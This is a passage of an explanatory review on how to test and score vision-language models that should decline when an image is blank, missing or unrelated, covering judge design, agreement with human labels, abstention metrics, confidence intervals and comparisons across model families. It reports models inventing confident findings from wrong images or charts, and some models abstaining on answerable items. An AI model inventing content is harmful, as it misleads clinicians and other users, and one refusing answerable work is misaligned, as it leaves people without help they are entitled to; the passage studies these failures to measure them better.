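A model's reason for declining also matters when the image doesn't match the task. Suppose a doctor uploads a photo of a dog instead of an X-ray, and the model declines to read it because "the X-ray is too blurry". A tester who only counts refusals will record a success, but the doctor will probably ask for a sharper copy of the same file. A useful score sheet records separately whether the model declined and whether it gave the right reason.

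### Three kinds of judge

A person or a program then has to label thousands of replies. The simplest method is a keyword rule, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to". It works well when a model has learned one fixed sentence for declining. On models that Ahmed and colleagues had trained to do this, searching for the sentence gave the same result as an AI judge on essentially every reply. On the original model, the two methods agreed on only 79% of replies. The AI judge found that the model had declined on 27% of the blank frames, while the search found no declines.

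A longer list of refusal phrases catches more abstentions, but it also miscounts some answers as abstentions. In a preliminary study by Ahmed and colleagues, 58 of the original model's 390 replies to matching images contained refusal wording, but their most informed judge counted only seven of the 390 as abstentions. A keyword rule would flag a sentence such as "I cannot give medical advice, but the left lung shows consolidation" even though it contains a diagnosis.

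The second kind of judge is a language model that reads only the reply. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the reply mentioned that an image was missing or needed, or expressed uncertainty. They counted a reply that did none of these as a mirage. This method is reasonable when no image was sent, because any confident description must be invented. It is unreliable when the model received the wrong image, because the judge cannot check the description against an image it does not see.

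Suppose the model answers the lung question with "This is a brown dog lying on a lawn." The keyword rule finds no refusal and records an answer. The reply-only judge finds no missing image and no doubt, so it records a mirage. Only a judge that knows the picture showed a dog can tell that the description is true and accept it. The likely verdicts on two other replies differ as well:

| Reply to the dog | Keyword rule | Reply-only judge | Judge that knows the image |
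|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a brown dog lying on a lawn." | Answer | Mirage | Acceptable |
| "I cannot assess a lung from a photo of a dog." | Abstention | Could go either way | Acceptable |
| "I cannot be certain, but the left lung looks clear." | Abstention | Not a mirage | Mirage |

Results from Ahmed and colleagues confirm the uncertainty in the second row. They used the reply-only prompt to judge answers from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among replies that did point out the problem, according to their better-informed judge, the reply-only judge still labelled 171 of the 257 replies to out-of-domain controls as mirages, along with 134 of 190 for in-domain controls and 33 of 136 for blank frames. In another case, a trained version of the model correctly described a black frame as "completely black, with no visible text", but the reply-only judge classified this as invented content.

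The measured mirage rate depends on the choice of judge. On the final test, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 75% with the reply-only judge and 45% with the judge that had information about the image.

### How the image-aware judge works

The judge that Ahmed and colleagues rely on is GPT-5.5. For each reply it receives the question with any options, a short caption of every image the model saw, a note on which kind of control it was, and the reply itself. It then answers four yes-or-no questions:

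- Does the reply give a substantive answer?
- Does it state that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that the image does not allow an answer?
- If the image is an unrelated one, is the reply about what that image shows?
- Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were present?

A fixed rule turns these answers into a verdict. A reply to a control is a mirage if the fourth answer is yes, or if the second and third are both no. For example, "This is a brown dog lying on a lawn" is not a mirage, because the third answer is yes and the fourth is no. If the model adds "and the left lung is clear", the fourth answer becomes yes and the reply is a mirage.

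The captions may be a weak point. Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote nearly all of them, in at most twelve words each, and one of the researchers checked 300 against their images. "Frontal chest X-ray" would be a fair caption for both the patient's film and another patient's, so it gives the judge little information on in-domain controls. To test whether this mattered, Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the images themselves for 12,000 replies. Its verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of them, and for 95.5% on in-domain controls. The captions are evidently good enough, but this agreement does not show that the verdicts are right, because the same judge could make the same mistake both times.

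### The check against people

Ahmed and colleagues had two annotators label 420 replies from five versions of the model, deliberately including many on which the two AI judges disagreed. The annotators saw the question, the images and the reply, without knowing which version had written it or what the judges had decided. They chose between four labels: mirage, acknowledges the problem, about the shown image, and unreadable or empty. A third person settled the 99 cases where the annotators disagreed. Because the sample had a larger share of difficult cases than the full set of replies, the researchers reweighted the results to match the full set.

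They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance. If a judge and a person agree on 85% of replies and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.25 divided by 0.40, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The image-aware judge reached 0.63 and the reply-only judge 0.47. Both found about 96% of the replies that people called mirages, but they also labeled many other replies as mirages. People agreed with only 60% of the image-aware judge's mirage labels and 48% of the reply-only judge's. These false alarms raised the overall mirage rate to 39% with the image-aware judge and 49% with the reply-only judge, compared with 25% when people judged the replies. Mirage rates from either judge are therefore probably too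 high, at least for models like these.

Agreement was excellent on blank frames (0.91 for the image-aware judge), weaker on in-domain controls (0.60) and weakest on out-of-domain controls (0.37). The last figure is surprising because an image of a dog is easier to tell from a lung image than two lung images are from each other. Gibberish replies partly explain it. One version of the model sometimes produced fragments such as ",metamodel", which count as mirages under the judge's rule because they neither flag a problem nor describe the image, but people gave them a separate label. When the researchers counted gibberish as a mirage in the human labels too, overall kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.84.

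Given the same four questions, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed with people more than GPT-5.5 did under the original labels (0.79), but less when gibberish counted as a mirage (0.63). So a minor decision about how to label gibberish determines which judge looks better. It is simpler to give gibberish replies their own category and report how many there are.

Other false alarms are harder to settle. In one case, a question about a sign came with a photograph of a wine label, and the model described partly legible text on "the sign in the background". The judge classified this as a mirage, while people decided that the reply was about the shown image. The judge's verdict is defensible because the reply calls a wine label a sign.

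Ahmed and colleagues write that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but their detailed results only partly support this. People and both judges agree on which two versions have the fewest mirages but disagree about the other three. People rank the original model as the worst, whereas the image-aware judge rates two of the trained versions as worse than the original. The judge can detect a large improvement, but detecting small differences between models requires human labels.

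### Partial answers and policy refusals

Many replies flag a problem and answer anyway. A model might write, "This appears to be a child's X-ray, although you describe an adult. The left lung is clear." Calling this reply an ordinary mirage would hide the fact that the model detected the mismatch. But the model also gave a finding it should have withheld, and a hurried reader may copy only that finding.

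It is best to record separately whether the reply points out the mismatch and whether it gives the requested answer. A reply counts as abstention only if it does not give the answer. A reply that points out the mismatch but still answers goes into a mixed category, which the tester can report alongside the abstention rate. On matching images, Ahmed and colleagues have a label for hedged replies but count them as answered.

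Some partial answers are entirely correct. If a photograph shows a crow but not enough detail to identify its species, the reply "a crow, but I can't tell which kind" correctly names the genus, the group of closely related species, and abstains on the species. Lawrence and colleagues score the genus separately for this reason. A tester who can only mark the reply as "answer" or "abstention" has to ignore either the correct genus or the appropriate abstention.

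Policy refusals need their own category because they can look like perfect abstention. If a chatbot declined every medical image with a content-policy message, a keyword rule would give it an abstention rate of 100%. That would be the best possible score on non-target controls and the worst on matching images, but neither score would measure whether the chatbot can recognise a wrong image.

The image-aware judge may still mistake a general refusal for recognition that the image does not fit the task. Its second question accepts a statement that the model cannot answer from the image, so it may also accept "I am unable to interpret medical images". A tester can add a question about the stated reason, with "the image does not fit", "policy" and "no reason given" as the choices. If the reply is only "I can't help with that", the tester has to compare it with the reply to the matching image.

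Ahmed and colleagues put empty replies in a separate category and never count them as abstentions, because an empty reply may result from a filter, a technical fault or a limit on reply length. An empty reply contains no false finding, but it gives the user no reason to check whether they attached the right file.

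## Turning replies into rates

Once every reply has a label, the tester can count them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, sorts replies into five categories for counting. The table applies this scheme to an invented test of 100 lung questions, each asked with the patient's own X-ray and three controls.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
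|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matching images | $N_1$ = 60 | $N_2$ = 30 | $N_3$ = 10 |
| 300 controls | none possible | $N_4$ = 60 | $N_5$ = 240 |

Any answer to a control counts as wrong. Two rates follow directly:

$$\text{abstention rate on controls} = \frac{N_5}{N_4+N_5} = \frac{240}{300} = 80\%$$

$$\text{false abstention rate} = \frac{N_3}{N_1+N_2+N_3} = \frac{10}{100} = 10\%$$

Some researchers instead report one abstention rate over all replies, here 250 of 400, or 62.5%. This rate counts good and bad abstentions together. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which tests language models on Arctic science, warns that a higher value is not necessarily better.

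### Precision, recall and F1

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_5}{N_3+N_5} = \frac{240}{250} = 96\%$$

Abstention recall has two definitions in the literature. *TIAR* (2026), which trains language models to abstain, uses the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. That is the same as the abstention rate on controls, 80%. Wen and colleagues also put wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator:

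$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_5}{N_2+N_4+N_5} = \frac{240}{330} = 73\%$$

The wider definition makes sense if a model should also decline anything it would get wrong. It is confusing for mismatched images, because a model that misreads more X-rays gets a lower recall even if it treats the controls as before.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

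It is 87% with the narrow recall and 83% with the wide one.

### Always abstain and never abstain

A policy of declining every image or answering every image is useless, but these numbers can hide that. Suppose the model in the example would get 65 of the 100 matching images right if it never declined.

| | Example model | Always abstain | Never abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate on controls | 80% | 100% | 0% |
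| False abstention rate | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | 96% | 75% | undefined |
| F1 (narrow recall) | 87% | 86% | undefined |
| Matching images answered correctly | 60% | 0% | 65% |

A model can get the best possible abstention rate on controls by always abstaining, or the best possible false abstention rate by never abstaining. F1 is meant to keep either strategy from scoring well, but always abstaining scores 86%, one point below a model that does useful work. When F1 uses the wide recall, always abstaining beats that model, 86% to 83%. It scores this well because three quarters of the images are controls, so abstaining at random is right three times out of four.

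In practice, F1 can also add little information beyond recall. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, reports precision close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets, so ranking the models by F1 gave mostly the same order as ranking them by recall.

Some models come close to these policies. When Miah and colleagues asked models to classify each image before answering, BLIP2, a small open model, accepted essentially every image as suitable, while Phi-3.5-Vision rejected nearly all of them.

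### Accuracy on both kinds of item, and a correlation

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report a pair of accuracies instead. Their benchmark has 2,079 questions about images and documents. They made a little under half of these unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or rewriting the question. The two accuracies, which come from the text-only study *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), are

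$$\text{answerable accuracy} = \frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2+N_3}, \qquad \text{unanswerable accuracy} = \frac{N_5}{N_4+N_5}.$$

The example model scores 60% and 80%. On the part of the benchmark drawn from university-level questions, always abstaining scored 0% and 100%, and never abstaining scored 60.6% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a standard prompt scored 60.7% and 1.2%, so in practice it was following the never-abstain policy, which could not be seen from its answerable accuracy alone.

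The pair doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions on matching images. An answerable accuracy of 60% could come from a model that answers on every matching image and gets 40% wrong, or from one that declines to answer on 40% and gets the rest right. Those models are very different to work with, so the false abstention rate is still needed.

For a single score, Madhusudhan and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is usually 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth. Their version, written with the five counts, is

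$$\text{MCC} = \frac{N_1N_5-(N_2+N_4)N_3}{\sqrt{(N_1+N_2+N_4)(N_1+N_3)(N_5+N_2+N_4)(N_5+N_3)}}$$

The example model has an MCC of 0.46. The MCC is undefined for both useless policies because its denominator is zero, so neither can be mistaken for a good model.

This version counts a misread X-ray the same way as an answered control. A model that declined all 300 controls and no matching images, but read only 60 of the 100 X-rays correctly, would score 0.73 despite abstaining perfectly. Random abstention also no longer scores zero. Madhusudhan and colleagues list an MCC of 0.000 for a policy that abstains at random half the time, but the counts implied by its accuracies give about −0.22 in their formula. The ordinary MCC, computed only from whether the image was a control and whether the model declined, would give zero. It gives the earlier example model 0.63, and it is the better choice for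 measuring abstention separately from reading skill.

### The area under the ROC curve

All of these measures describe a model at one threshold. If a system scores how well the image fits the question, as Miah and colleagues' detector does, the tester can try every threshold. Each threshold gives a false abstention rate and an abstention rate on controls. Plotting the second against the first gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from never abstaining in one corner to always abstaining in the opposite corner.

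The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{match}} > s_{\text{control}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{match}} = s_{\text{control}})$$

Suppose three matching images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one matching image and one control, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

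AUROC measures how well a model's score separates images that match the task from those that don't, and it doesn't depend on the threshold the engineers choose. Two products could share an AUROC of 0.9 while one declined almost nothing and the other almost everything, so AUROC can't replace the two abstention rates. A model that replies only in words, with no score, gives a single point instead of an ROC curve.

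AUROC also depends on the mix of controls. With blanks left out, the full detector of Miah and colleagues reached 0.918 on their test set, the average of 0.876 on in-domain controls and 0.961 on out-of-domain ones, which were equally common. With twice as many out-of-domain controls as in-domain ones, it would have scored 0.933.

### Dividing by all inputs or by the controls

Papers also use different denominators. Ahmed and colleagues divide the number of mirages by the number of controls, so their mirage rate can reach 100%. Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including the matching images, which by definition cannot produce a mirage. Since 75% of their inputs are controls, a model that answers everything gets 75%, the worst possible score.

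To convert such a figure, divide it by the share of controls:

$$\text{mirage rate on controls} = \frac{\text{mirage rate over all inputs}}{\text{share of controls}} = \frac{57.3\%}{0.75} = 76.4\%$$

Under an ordinary prompt, the lowest rate that Miah and colleagues report for any of their 14 models is 57.3%. The model with that rate answered more than three quarters of the controls, although the rate alone could suggest that it was right nearly half the time.

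Unconverted figures are most misleading when someone compares papers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Miah and colleagues report 73.7%, which converts to 98.3%. Ahmed and colleagues found 75% with the judge that reads only the reply. The results differ by 23 points, although they look the same before conversion. Differences in the prompts may explain the gap.

Miah and colleagues defend their denominator on the grounds that the resulting rate measures the risk that a random incoming request wrongly gets through to the model. That would be right if three quarters of incoming requests had the wrong image. They acknowledge that the rate scales with the share of mismatches, which is surely far lower in most real uses. If the share were 1%, a model that answered 76.4% of mismatches would produce a mirage on about 0.8% of requests.

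### When mismatches are rare

Abstention precision changes even more. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests and 1% of them have the wrong image. The model abstains on 90% of the mismatches and on 10% of the rest:

- Of the 100 mismatched requests, it declines 90.
- Of the 9,900 matching requests, it declines 990.

Only 90 of its 1,080 abstentions are correct, or about 8%. In a four-image test the same model would have a precision of 96%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of mismatches, $r$ the abstention rate on them and $f$ the false abstention rate,

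$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The rates $r$ and $f$ are the same in the test and the hospital, as long as the images in both are of similar kinds. This is a good reason to report both rates and let each user calculate precision for their own setting.

A precision of 8% may be acceptable if declining only means asking the user to check the attachment, with 990 needless checks for 90 wrong images caught. But staff may stop reading the warnings if they find that eleven out of twelve are false. For half the abstentions to be correct, the false abstention rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%. Ahmed and colleagues' trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average false abstention rate of 14.8% over four training runs, which would mean about 1,465 needless abstentions in this hospital.

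### How much 20 controls can prove

Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 20 controls. The usual 95% interval for an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ items is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

When $\hat{p}=1$, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and shows no uncertainty, even though the test had only 20 images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this formula for small tests. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. Madhusudhan and colleagues use the same standard error in their work on abstention, and report 100.0 ± 0.0 for a baseline that declined all 253 unanswerable questions in one set.

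Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%, and a model that misses one mismatch in eight could produce this perfect score. When a model declines every control, the lower end of the interval simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, where $n$ is the number of controls and $z$ is 1.96. A tester therefore needs 73 controls without a failure to raise the lower end to 95%, and 381 to raise it to 99%.

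One failure widens the interval further. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), which tests whether models can tell what is visible in a photograph, gives an interval of 77% to 99% for a model that got 20 of 21 items right. Samples this small are common, because a test with several hundred images may have only 20 or 30 of any one kind of control.

F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval computed from the underlying counts.

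### Repeated runs and shared images

A tester with 20 controls might ask about each one ten times and report 200 abstentions out of 200. Counting these as 200 separate controls would give a Wilson interval of 98% to 100%, which is too narrow because the tester still has only 20 images, and a model that spots a black frame once will probably spot it again. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against pooling repeated answers and recommends averaging them for each question first.

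Asking each question several times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's replies. In Miller's example, where answers are scored right or wrong and questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance of the final score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the tester's choice of questions.

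Several questions about one image raise the same problem. If a model fails to notice that an X-ray belongs to a child, it will probably fail on the heart question as well as the lung question. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all $n$ items, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences $s_i - \bar{s}$ for the items in cluster $c$. When items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, which increases the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

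Resampling by group does the same job without a formula. To compare two versions of a model on the 1,000 test questions of Ahmed and colleagues, the method is to:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all four replies from each version whenever a question is drawn.
3. Compute both mirage rates on this sample and take the difference.
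4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

The method keeps the four replies together, so it never treats them as four independent pieces of evidence. Using the same questions for both versions also reduces the effect of chance differences in question difficulty. For one training run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell by 30.6 percentage points, with an interval of 28.4 to 32.9.

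Ahmed and colleagues resample single questions rather than clusters of related questions, so two questions about the same X-ray count as independent. Their intervals are therefore probably a little too narrow. This hardly matters for a drop of 30 points, but it could matter for a difference of two or three.

Resampling fails on very small sets. If a model declined 20 of 20 controls, every resample also shows 100%, and the interval again has zero width. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width when there were few clusters. For larger tests, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired questions and repeated answers.

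An interval also covers only the source of error that the tester resampled. Four training runs of the same recipe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mirage rates from 5.5% to 14.4% and false abstention rates from 3.5% to 25.0%. The interval for any one run is only a few points wide and does not account for variation between runs or for mistakes by the judge.

### What to state with an abstention rate

A reader can check and reuse an abstention rate if the tester states:

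- the number of matching images and of each kind of control, and how many separate source images they come from;
- the abstention rate for each kind of control, next to the false abstention rate and the accuracy on matching images;
- what each rate is divided by, and the raw counts;
- the number of mixed, empty and unreadable replies and how they were scored, since in Tripathi's test one model gave unreadable output on 49 of 300 items;
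- the exact prompts, the judge and how often the judge agreed with people;
- the number of runs, the type of interval and the unit of resampling;
- the share of mismatches assumed in any figure for precision or F1.

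## How much model families differ

Miah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on the four-image test, asking 14 models the same questions under two prompts. In the bare prompt, they told the model to answer directly without explanation, and to give only the letter if the question had options. In the structured prompt, they told it to first label the image as related to the question, real but unrelated, or blank, and to write a fixed refusal unless the image was related.

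The table shows seven of the 14 models. The share of controls answered is the published mirage rate divided by 0.75, because controls make up three quarters of the inputs. Under the structured prompt, a control counts as answered if the model labelled it "related". Label accuracy is the share of all images, including matching ones, that the model labelled correctly.

| Model | Year | Controls answered, bare prompt | Controls answered, structured prompt | Label accuracy, structured prompt |
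|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 76.4% | 15.3% | 87.8% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 91.9% | 16.1% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 96.8% | 23.6% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 98.1% | 13.2% | 88.7% |
| Gemma3-4B (Google) | 2025 | 98.5% | 80.9% | 34.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (Microsoft) | 2024 | 99.9% | 11.9% | 47.7% |
| BLIP2 (Salesforce) | 2023 | 99.9% | 100% | 25.0% |

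Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had all released successors to these models by December 2026, so even the newest results are for an earlier generation. The 14 models include no version of Google's Gemini. With more than 11,000 controls per model, chance could shift any of these rates by only about a percentage point.

### When nothing tells the model to check

Under the bare prompt, every model except Claude Opus 4.8 answered more than 90% of the controls, and three small open models answered all of them. One question was about a "medium density" near the front wall of the abdomen. GPT-5.4 reported free air when given the matching CT scan, but said the density was the liver when given an unrelated picture.

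These rates probably understate the differences between the models. The prompt forbade explanations, and in five of the ten collections the questions were multiple choice, so a model could decline only by breaking the instructions. The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw only the reply and checked it for uncertainty or any mention of a missing image, so it could count a hedged answer as an abstention. Claude's 20-point lead over GPT-5.4 could therefore come from declining more often, hedging more often, or giving explanations despite the prompt.

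Ahmed and colleagues found much larger differences among open models when they dropped the instruction to answer directly and used a judge that knew what the image showed. Before any extra training, their ten models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the controls. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at the low end, yet it answered 98.3% of the controls under Miah and colleagues' bare prompt. All the open models in the 14-model comparison except Kimi-K3 fall between 95% and 100% under that prompt, so most of the variation seems to be hidden there.

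An older medical test also allowed models to object. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) took 203 orthopaedic cases from eight hospitals and replaced each patient's images with images of a different body part. For example, a history of a knee injury might be paired with a shoulder MRI. The prompt asked for a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, and a model passed only if it pointed out the conflict. In a typical failure, a model reported a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which is in the knee, from the shoulder scan.

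Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out 35.0% of the conflicts, Llama-3.2-Vision 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0% (two of 203). The families differed even without being told to look for a mismatch. But the test had no matching condition in which to count false alarms, so it cannot rule out that Claude objected more often to everything. All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about their developers' current models.

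### When the prompt asks for a check

With the structured prompt, the share of controls that the 14 models answered ranged from 9.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 100% (BLIP2). The models fell into two groups on label accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3, GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL labelled 82% to 89% of the images correctly, while the other eight labelled 25% to 59% correctly.

Miah and colleagues conclude that capable models partly correct themselves when told to classify the image, while weaker ones remain overconfident. That fits most of the table, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, is in the upper group.

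Phi-3.5-Vision answered fewer controls than Claude only because it labelled nearly every image "unrelated". Half of the test images are real and unrelated, so a model that always used that label would be 50% accurate, and Phi scored 47.7%. BLIP2 scored 25.0%, the same as a model would get by labelling every image "related".

The two structured-prompt columns also give an upper bound on how often a model rejected a matching image. A model can get a label wrong by accepting a control, rejecting a matching image, or confusing an unrelated image with a blank one. GPT-5.4 got 18.1% of its labels wrong, and accepted controls account for 17.7 of those percentage points, which leaves 0.4 points for the other two errors together. Matching images are a quarter of the test, so GPT-5.4 rejected at most 1.6% of them (0.4 / 0.25).

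The same calculation gives a ceiling of 2.4% for Kimi-K3, 2.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. So these models rarely rejected the right image, and nearly all their mistakes came from accepting a wrong one. Some of those acceptances may have been correct, since an in-domain control image can happen to show what the question asks about.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the fewest controls of any model, but it may also have rejected up to about 31% of the images it should have accepted, so it would be premature to rank it above GPT-5.4. Its error rates were very different when Ahmed and colleagues used their own prompt for the same purpose, telling it to check the image first. With that prompt, it produced mirages on only 0.8% of controls but declined 71.4% of the matching images.

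Miah and colleagues also report how often two models answered the controls with real content on the training questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 14.0% of these controls and InternVL2-8B answered 36.5%. InternVL2-8B, a small open model, answered 25.2% of all controls. Together with the overall rates, these figures imply that both models recognised almost every black frame and differ in how they handle real pictures that don't fit the task.

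An average over ten collections can also hide a complete failure on one. On ReXVQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, the labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguished matching images from controls no better than chance, even when the control came from another collection. A hospital that chose the model for its overall 9.6% could not use its labels to tell whether X-rays like these matched the question.

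### Differences within a family

The gap between two versions of a model can be as large as the gap between developers. For example, in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Dental Chart Image Interpretation*, Cho, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested the nine OpenAI models available in ChatGPT in one week of August 2025. They uploaded screenshots of 15 patients' dental charts and asked 24 questions about each patient. Six of the questions were about something the chart did not contain, such as the length of a root canal that the tooth did not have, so the correct reply was that the chart had no record of it.

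This is not a test with non-target controls, because every chart belonged to the right patient and only the requested fact was missing. It still measures whether a model declines when the image does not support an answer. On the 90 questions of this kind, the models invented an answer at these rates:

| Model (August 2025) | Invented answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 2.2% | 1% to 8% |
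| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.4% | 2% to 11% |
| GPT-5 (default) | 28.9% | 21% to 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.7% | 37% to 57% |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because each chart supplied six questions, but the gap between the top two models and the bottom two is far too wide to be chance. A professor and two first-year residents answered the same questions and never invented anything. Two dentists later reviewed the six inventions by GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking without knowing which model had written each one. They rated all six clinically consequential, meaning the error could plausibly change how someone read the chart or managed the patient, or teach a false clinical fact.

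Cho and colleagues write that less capable models made up more information. The most and least capable models fit this pattern, but the default GPT-5 doesn't fit it well. It ranked first of the nine models for similarity to the reference answers on questions that required interpreting several chart entries, but eighth on questions about missing facts. GPT-4.1 ranked eighth overall and fourth on missing facts. A buyer who chose a model for its skill at reading charts could easily have ended up with one that made up information.

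The default GPT-5 was also not quite a single model, because ChatGPT routed each request to a faster or slower mode, and the researchers could neither see nor control which. The 28.9% is the rate a subscriber would have got that week, and a fixed version called through the API might have had a different rate.

Newer versions do not always do better. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not attached, the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher average mirage rate than its predecessors. Meta's family did improve in the 14-model comparison, where Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered 79.5% of the controls under the structured prompt and Llama-4-Scout answered 36.7%. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models did not consistently do better either. The 7B, 32B and 72B versions answered 9.6%, 18.0% and 13.2% of the controls.

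### Declining when the answer is in view

A model family that declines more often on controls may also decline more often on images that support an answer. Tripathi tested nine models for this second tendency between January and March 2026. Each item in his benchmark pairs a photograph with a yes-or-no question about what is visible, such as whether a laundry basket is in the picture. In the prompt, he told the models not to guess and offered "abstain" as a third reply. All 300 scored items have a definite answer, so abstaining on any of them is an error.

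GPT-5 abstained on 78 items, or 26%. The older GPT-4o abstained on 16, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. These three counts are too close to rank the models. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the small open models, abstained on 50 items and returned unreadable output on 49 others.

GPT-5 abstained more often than GPT-4o but was only slightly more accurate on the items it answered, at 85.1% against 83.1%. Over all 300 items, GPT-5 gave about 189 correct answers and GPT-4o about 236. Some of GPT-5's abstentions may be near misses, because certain questions make it easy to abstain by mistake. If a photo shows a sign too far away to read and the question is whether the text is clearly readable, the correct answer is "no". A model that tries to read the sign, fails and abstains has detected the problem but given the wrong label.

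GPT-5 appears to abstain too rarely on the dental charts and too often on Tripathi's photographs. The tasks and instructions differed. Tripathi told the models not to guess, while Cho and colleagues told them to review the images and answer the questions. Routing inside ChatGPT may also have contributed. Either rate alone would be a misleading measure of how readily "GPT-5" abstains.

A model that rarely abstains when it should answer can still misread images. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about as rarely as GPT-4o, but it was right on only 68.4% of the items it answered.

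### A comparison without images

If the spread between models came only from how well they see images, it should shrink on a text-only test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test. The researchers invented 200 names of bacteria and asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, how much they knew about each one. The models could choose "limited", "moderate" or "extensive", and the prompt told them to reply "NA" if the name was not a real or recognised species.

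The names came in four kinds, with 50 of each:

- two English words, such as "Amber Field";
- invented Latin, such as "Solispira lumina";
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum";
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Temporibacter coli".

"Amber Field" resembles an out-of-domain control because it does not look like a bacterium's name. "Mycobacterium ferrum" is closer to an in-domain control because the genus is real, and a model would need detailed knowledge of the genus to reject the species name.

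The models claimed some knowledge of the invented species in about a third of all replies, but the rate ranged from 0.5% (one name out of 200) for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's small llama-3.2-3b-instruct. OpenAI's gpt-5 accepted 2.5% of the names and xAI's grok-4 accepted 4%. This test used no images, so models can differ this much for reasons other than how well they interpret images, though the differences in the image results may have another cause.

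Wording also mattered more for some models than for others. Münch and colleagues wrote three versions of the question, and only the two longer ones included the explicit instruction allowing "NA" for unrecognised names. The small model llama-3-8b-instruct accepted 98% of the names with the shortest version and 97.5% with the middle one, so the instruction made almost no difference. The rate fell to 74% with the longest version, which also defined limited, moderate and extensive knowledge. Larger models such as GPT-4 accepted almost none of the names with any version.

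On a separate set of nearly 3,900 real species, gpt-5-nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" about twice as often as the other models tested. Part of gpt-5-nano's near-perfect score on the invented names, the highest of any model, may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "NA". This tendency is much milder than that of Phi-3.5-Vision, which rejected nearly everything, but for both models the score on fakes alone makes the model look better than it is.

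### Whether family rankings hold

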